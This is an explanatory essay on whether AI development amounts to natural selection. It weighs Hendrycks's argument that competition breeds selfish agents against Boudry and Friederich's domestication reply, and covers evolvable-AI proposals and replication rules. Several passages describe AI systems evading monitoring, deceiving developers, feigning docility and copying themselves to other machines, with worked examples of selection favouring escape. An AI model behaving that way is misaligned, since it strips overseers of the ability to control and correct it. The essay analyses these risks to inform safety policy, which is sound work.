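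Some of that evidence comes from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve memory and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools, and one named Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. The selection effect guarantees intelligence only in our own lineage. Because octopuses and crows evolved it too, considerable intelligence was probably not very hard to evolve once simple nervous systems existed.

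This doesn't rule out luck at earlier or later steps. All these animals inherited neurons, which according to Shulman and Bostrom evolved only once. They may also have inherited some less visible feature that made larger brains possible. We know of no other lineage that reached human-level intelligence, though the first species to do so may prevent others from following.

The timing of evolution is another clue to how much computation it would need. The physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took a large part of Earth's habitable lifetime to evolve. There is no obvious reason for the typical time to be so close to the lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, intelligence would probably have appeared earlier. Carter therefore thought it was probably much longer, which would make Earth one of the rare planets where intelligence appeared in time.

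The same timing limits how many lucky steps there can have been. Suppose intelligence required n hard steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. The chance of completing them all within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a lifetime T, the share that finish by time t is therefore

(t/T)ⁿ

If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence appeared with 1.1 billion left, it appeared 80% of the way through the habitable period. With seven hard steps, 21% of planets where intelligence evolves would reach it this early. With a hundred, only about one in five billion would, so hundreds of hard steps are very unlikely.

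But the time each step took is weak evidence of how hard it was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with five locks that take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick on average. If people have only one hour, the few who open all five will have spent about the same time on each of the three hardest, because anyone who took longer failed. This would be true even if the hardest lock took a million years on average.

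Making up for luck might still take fairly little extra computation. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by Ege Erdil that it would raise Cotra's figure by at most six orders of magnitude. The increase is limited because extra time raises the chance of every step. If only one planet in 10²⁰ succeeded and success required six hard steps, running one simulated planet about 2,000 times longer would improve its chances roughly as much as simulating 10²⁰ planets, since 2,000⁶ is close to 10²⁰. With three hard steps, it would have to run about five million times longer.

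Some steps that were hard for life may be easy for software. The origin of self-copying is often proposed as a hard step, but about one in 29 million random programs in the BFF language is a replicator. The evolution of neurons is more worrying, because their nearest equivalent in software is a general ability to learn. If that ability took extraordinary luck to evolve in animals, evolving programs would need similar luck, or people would have to supply it.

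## Selection by people and selection without them

People still decide which AI systems to copy and which to abandon, so the selection is mostly artificial. Capable AI could arise without a designer only if natural selection took over. Researchers disagree about how close AI development is to that point, and about what sort of AI would result.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks expects the most influential AI systems to become selfish. He argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that it tends to favour selfish behaviour. He uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps to spread a system's own information, often to the detriment of others, whether or not the system intends this. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to mate sooner and can have his cubs.

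Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to AI systems because they meet Lewontin's conditions. AI systems will vary because companies and armies want agents for different purposes. New systems will resemble old ones, since developers reuse designs and data even when they train a model from scratch. Some systems will spread further than others, because companies improve the products that sell and imitate their competitors' successes.

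Competition between companies is also Hendrycks's main reason for expecting AI agents to be selfish. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options and should do better. Companies that check every decision will be slower than those that trust their agents, so he expects checking to decline. Agents would eventually design their own successors, with little human influence over the result. A few careful developers couldn't prevent this, because less scrupulous agents would outcompete theirs.

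Whether law-breaking agents spread faster than honest ones depends on how much more they earn and how many of them regulators shut down. Suppose the use of each agent grows in line with its earnings, and the law-breaking agent earns 10% more. The ratio of law-breaking to honest agents then grows by 10% a year, or tenfold in about 24 years. If regulators shut down 10% of the law-breaking agents every year, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 a year, and the honest agents slowly gain. If regulators shut down only 5%, the factor is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and the law-breaking agents gain instead.

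Competition can therefore favour either kind of agent, and people have some influence over which. Hendrycks allows for this, since he proposes countering the evolutionary pressure with regulation and institutions that encourage cooperation.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding can meet them as easily as selection in the wild. But the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks uses the broad meaning to show that AI evolves, then the narrow one to predict that it will tend towards selfishness.

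Boudry and Friederich's view that populations meet these conditions to different degrees comes from Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, which places a population on several scales from typical to marginal cases. AI development is some distance from the typical case on at least four of these scales.

| | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
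| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from competitors and older systems |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Mainly engineers who can partly predict the effects |
| What determines reproduction | Survival in an environment | People's decisions |

Boudry and Friederich consider control over selection the most important of these differences, and compare current AI to domesticated animals. People decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself. House cats are less completely domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

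Domestication can produce the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and a dog that attacks people often dies before it can breed. But people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

This is a convincing answer to the claim that meeting Lewontin's conditions makes AI selfish, but a weaker one to the worry about companies. A business that buys the more profitable agent may not know that the agent makes its extra money by breaking the law. People would then be selecting for law-breaking even though they control the agent's reproduction. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that market competition can produce outcomes that no company intended, though they deny that it amounts to blind selection.

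A process is also no less dangerous for being less typical of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers share improvements between unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares similar borrowing to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics by taking genes from other lineages. An AI system might work out which abilities it needed to survive, then find code for them on the internet. This would be further from Darwin's theory than waiting for a lucky mutation, and probably much faster.

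### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS* in April 2026. The abstract defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In the paper's breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In its ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Cheating, parasitism and deception then evolve even in very simple systems, as parasites did in Tierra.

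*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also raises concerns about selection by people. Farmers breed animals for traits such as milk and fur, which don't affect the farmers' control over them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which the article says makes AI systems better able to deceive people and escape.

Price's equation shows how selection for one trait can change another. If models with higher test scores also tend to be better at escaping monitoring, selecting for high scores raises the average ability to escape it. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a test, and can escape monitoring 2%, 3% and 7% of the time, respectively. A developer who keeps only the highest scorer unintentionally raises the average from 4% to 7%.

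Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), in a longer version of it, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and in a short commentary in *PNAS*. He points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. In his view, a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

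The chess example supports his view that ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so playing better gives it no new way to escape. Agents that can write and run code aren't limited in this way, and some have already copied themselves to other machines in tests.

In their reply to the commentary, Müller and colleagues add that developers can judge complicated AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

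In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is a risk, but notes that dog breeders also judged animals by their appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a developer who misjudges a model may already have millions of people using it, while a breeder's mistake is limited to one dangerous dog and perhaps some puppies.

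### When control is imperfect

Antibiotics kill most bacteria, but the survivors tend to be resistant, and their descendants take over. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect the same of any attempt to control evolving AI that isn't completely effective, because the systems that escape control will be the ones that reproduce.

Suppose every agent makes 20 copies of itself and then stops running. A defence removes 99% of the copies of ordinary agents but only 90% of the copies of a rare variant. An ordinary agent leaves 0.2 surviving copies on average, and the variant leaves two. If the population starts with a million ordinary agents and one variant, there will be about 64 of each after six generations. After ten, the ordinary agents will have almost disappeared, and the variant will have about a thousand copies.

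The defence has selected strongly for escape, as the argument predicts, but it has also kept the population small. Without it, both kinds would have multiplied twentyfold every generation until there were no more machines to hold them.

An imperfect defence would also be enough in this example. If it removed 96% of the variant's copies, each copy would leave 0.8 surviving copies on average, and the whole line would produce only about four descendants before dying out. Control works as long as each copy of every variant that arises leaves fewer than one surviving copy on average. This is still hard to achieve, because defenders don't know in advance which variants will arise, and every additional copy is another chance for a better one. Controls with a wide margin are therefore worth having even if some copies get through.

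### Hard cases

Selection by people is easy to tell from selection without them in dogs and in Tierra, but harder in some AI systems. One test for a doubtful case is whether copying would continue if people stopped making choices. Tierra's programs would keep reproducing for as long as the computer ran, while most dog breeds would soon lose their distinctive traits.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and publish the result. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this process looks more like ecology than animal breeding, because so many users, hobbyists and competitors now influence which versions spread. *Darwin's LLMs* goes further and describes natural selection as already shaping AI, regardless of anyone's intentions.

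Boudry answers that breeding by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without any plan, produced medieval crops and most dog breeds. He adds that breeders with different aims are less likely to produce a single selfish type. That is true where their aims differ, but people who want agents for different jobs may all prefer ones that need little supervision, and selection would then push every line in the same direction.

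The spread of published models is artificial selection, because it would stop if people stopped downloading them, but nobody is in charge of it. Unlike a dog breeder, who can end a line, a developer who has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

A social media company might test two versions of the program that recommends posts to users, and keep the one that holds their attention longer. If that version does so by making people anxious, the company has selected for causing anxiety, perhaps without knowing it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that selection for engagement can bring back selfish traits that the original developers tried to remove. Boudry compares such products to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He blames the harm on the pursuit of profit and sees no need to call the program selfish.

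He is right about the kind of selection, since the company chose the score and decides which version to run. But the example also shows that control over reproduction does not guarantee a good result. People often pass on the posts, however, without much thought, and Boudry and Friederich themselves think ideas that spread this way evolve fairly blindly. So a recommendation system that people have bred can be part of the environment in which posts evolve more freely.

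Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify their own code, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. The search can run for days without anyone approving each new agent, but it always selects for scores on those tests, so it is artificial selection by the definition used here. The agents would move towards natural selection if they could start new copies on other machines, where lasting longer or spreading further would matter more than test scores.

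### Whether deception has evolved

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that AI systems are already skilled at deception, which makes it harder for breeders to tell which ones are safe. Boudry thinks most of this deception is only apparent. Language models learn to continue text that people wrote, so a model given a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might say, just as it will write declarations of love when given a romance.

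Boudry argues that deception counts as an evolved trait only if deceptive systems left more copies than honest ones over many generations and passed the trait on. A moth does not know what the misleading patterns on its wings do, but its ancestors survived more often because of them. Language models have no such history, and developers who notice deceptive behaviour usually retrain the model to remove it, so deception should be a disadvantage. *Instrumental succession* likewise contrasts the evolved history of humans, whose minds ultimately serve reproduction, with the engineered history of AI.

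In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that the origin of the deception matters less than its effects. A system that can deceive people gains leverage over them, and might use it to acquire other abilities, such as copying itself with differences that later copies inherit. Evolution could then begin with deception that training had produced.

Boudry denies that programs have any self-interest for this leverage to serve. An animal's goals are lasting drives tied to its own survival, while a program's goals are narrow targets that people set. A language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. One reader of the essay objected that this describes chatbots better than agents, which already pursue goals for about an hour, and for longer every year.

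Boudry has the better case on whether deception has evolved, since nobody has traced a line of AI systems in which deceptive ones outcompeted honest ones. But this doesn't settle how dangerous deception is, because a false report can mislead an operator whether or not the system gains from it. Retraining also works only against deception that developers notice, so the kinds they miss survive into the next version.

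A related worry is that an AI system could work out what its developers were selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system might do this, but point out that the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. If the system had become selfish for some other reason, the danger would be real, but natural selection would not be the cause.

### AI that goes feral

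Domesticated animals go feral when they escape and start choosing their own mates. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of the biology, domestication can leave animals and plants poorly suited to life in the wild, but many return to it successfully. A reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Feral AI would probably also start with the habits its developers trained into it, but selection would not preserve any habit that slowed down copying.

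Boudry accepts that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose, and that removing every copy would be very hard. But he doesn't expect a catastrophe. His closest comparison is malware, which hasn't caused one in decades of conflict with its defences. He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and he expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones.

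Defenders have had decades of practice against malware written by people but hardly any against programs that evolve, so the malware record is less reassuring than it looks. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as only a marginal case of natural selection.

The comparison with parasites depends on whether feral AI would need people. A program that relies on people to run power stations and replace broken computers would gain nothing from destroying them. If AI systems could maintain their own machines, they would be more like competitors for the same resources. Boudry mentions that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but replies that feral AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI, a protection those animals lacked. This reply is fair if the well-behaved systems are at least as capable as the feral ones and defenders have time to use them.

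Feral AI wouldn't need human-level intelligence to do damage. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving physical robots might do serious harm with the intelligence of an animal, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

Boudry and Friederich suggest that feral AI, if sufficiently intelligent, might plan its own evolution by choosing which features to keep, rather than evolve blindly. It would then select by its own criteria, which might be better or worse for people than blind selection.

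Despite these disputes, both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without supervision and passed on their differences. Hendrycks thinks competition between companies already amounts to natural selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think only that current research is getting close to it, and Boudry thinks it is still a long way off.

### Proposals to restrict replication

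Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want AI reproduction to remain under central human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". They also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing the selection pressures so that deception becomes a disadvantage. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm.

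Boudry objects that this principle tends to ignore the benefits of new technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, and that opposition led to more deaths from air pollution. He also blames it for the suspension of a COVID vaccine over blood clots, which the disease itself caused far more often. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

Few people have a legitimate reason to release an agent that copies itself without permission, so banning this would do little harm. Complete central control would affect many harmless uses, because it would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can copy. The case for central control therefore depends much more on how close the danger is than the case for a ban does.

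Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose something in between. They would have regulators check an AI system, together with the software around it, for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting, further training or merging.
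- Rewards, market success, survival or evasion favour some versions over others.
- It has access to an outside environment, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The first four properties cover Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth gives a system somewhere to spread. A recommendation system might have several of the five but still depend on a company to install each new version. An agent that could rent its own computers would be much closer to having all five.

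Rana and Singh would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would also require tests of whether people can still shut an agent down in unfamiliar conditions, and a way to revoke every variant. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and changes to the model. These records would have to include the notes that self-copying agents leave for their successors.
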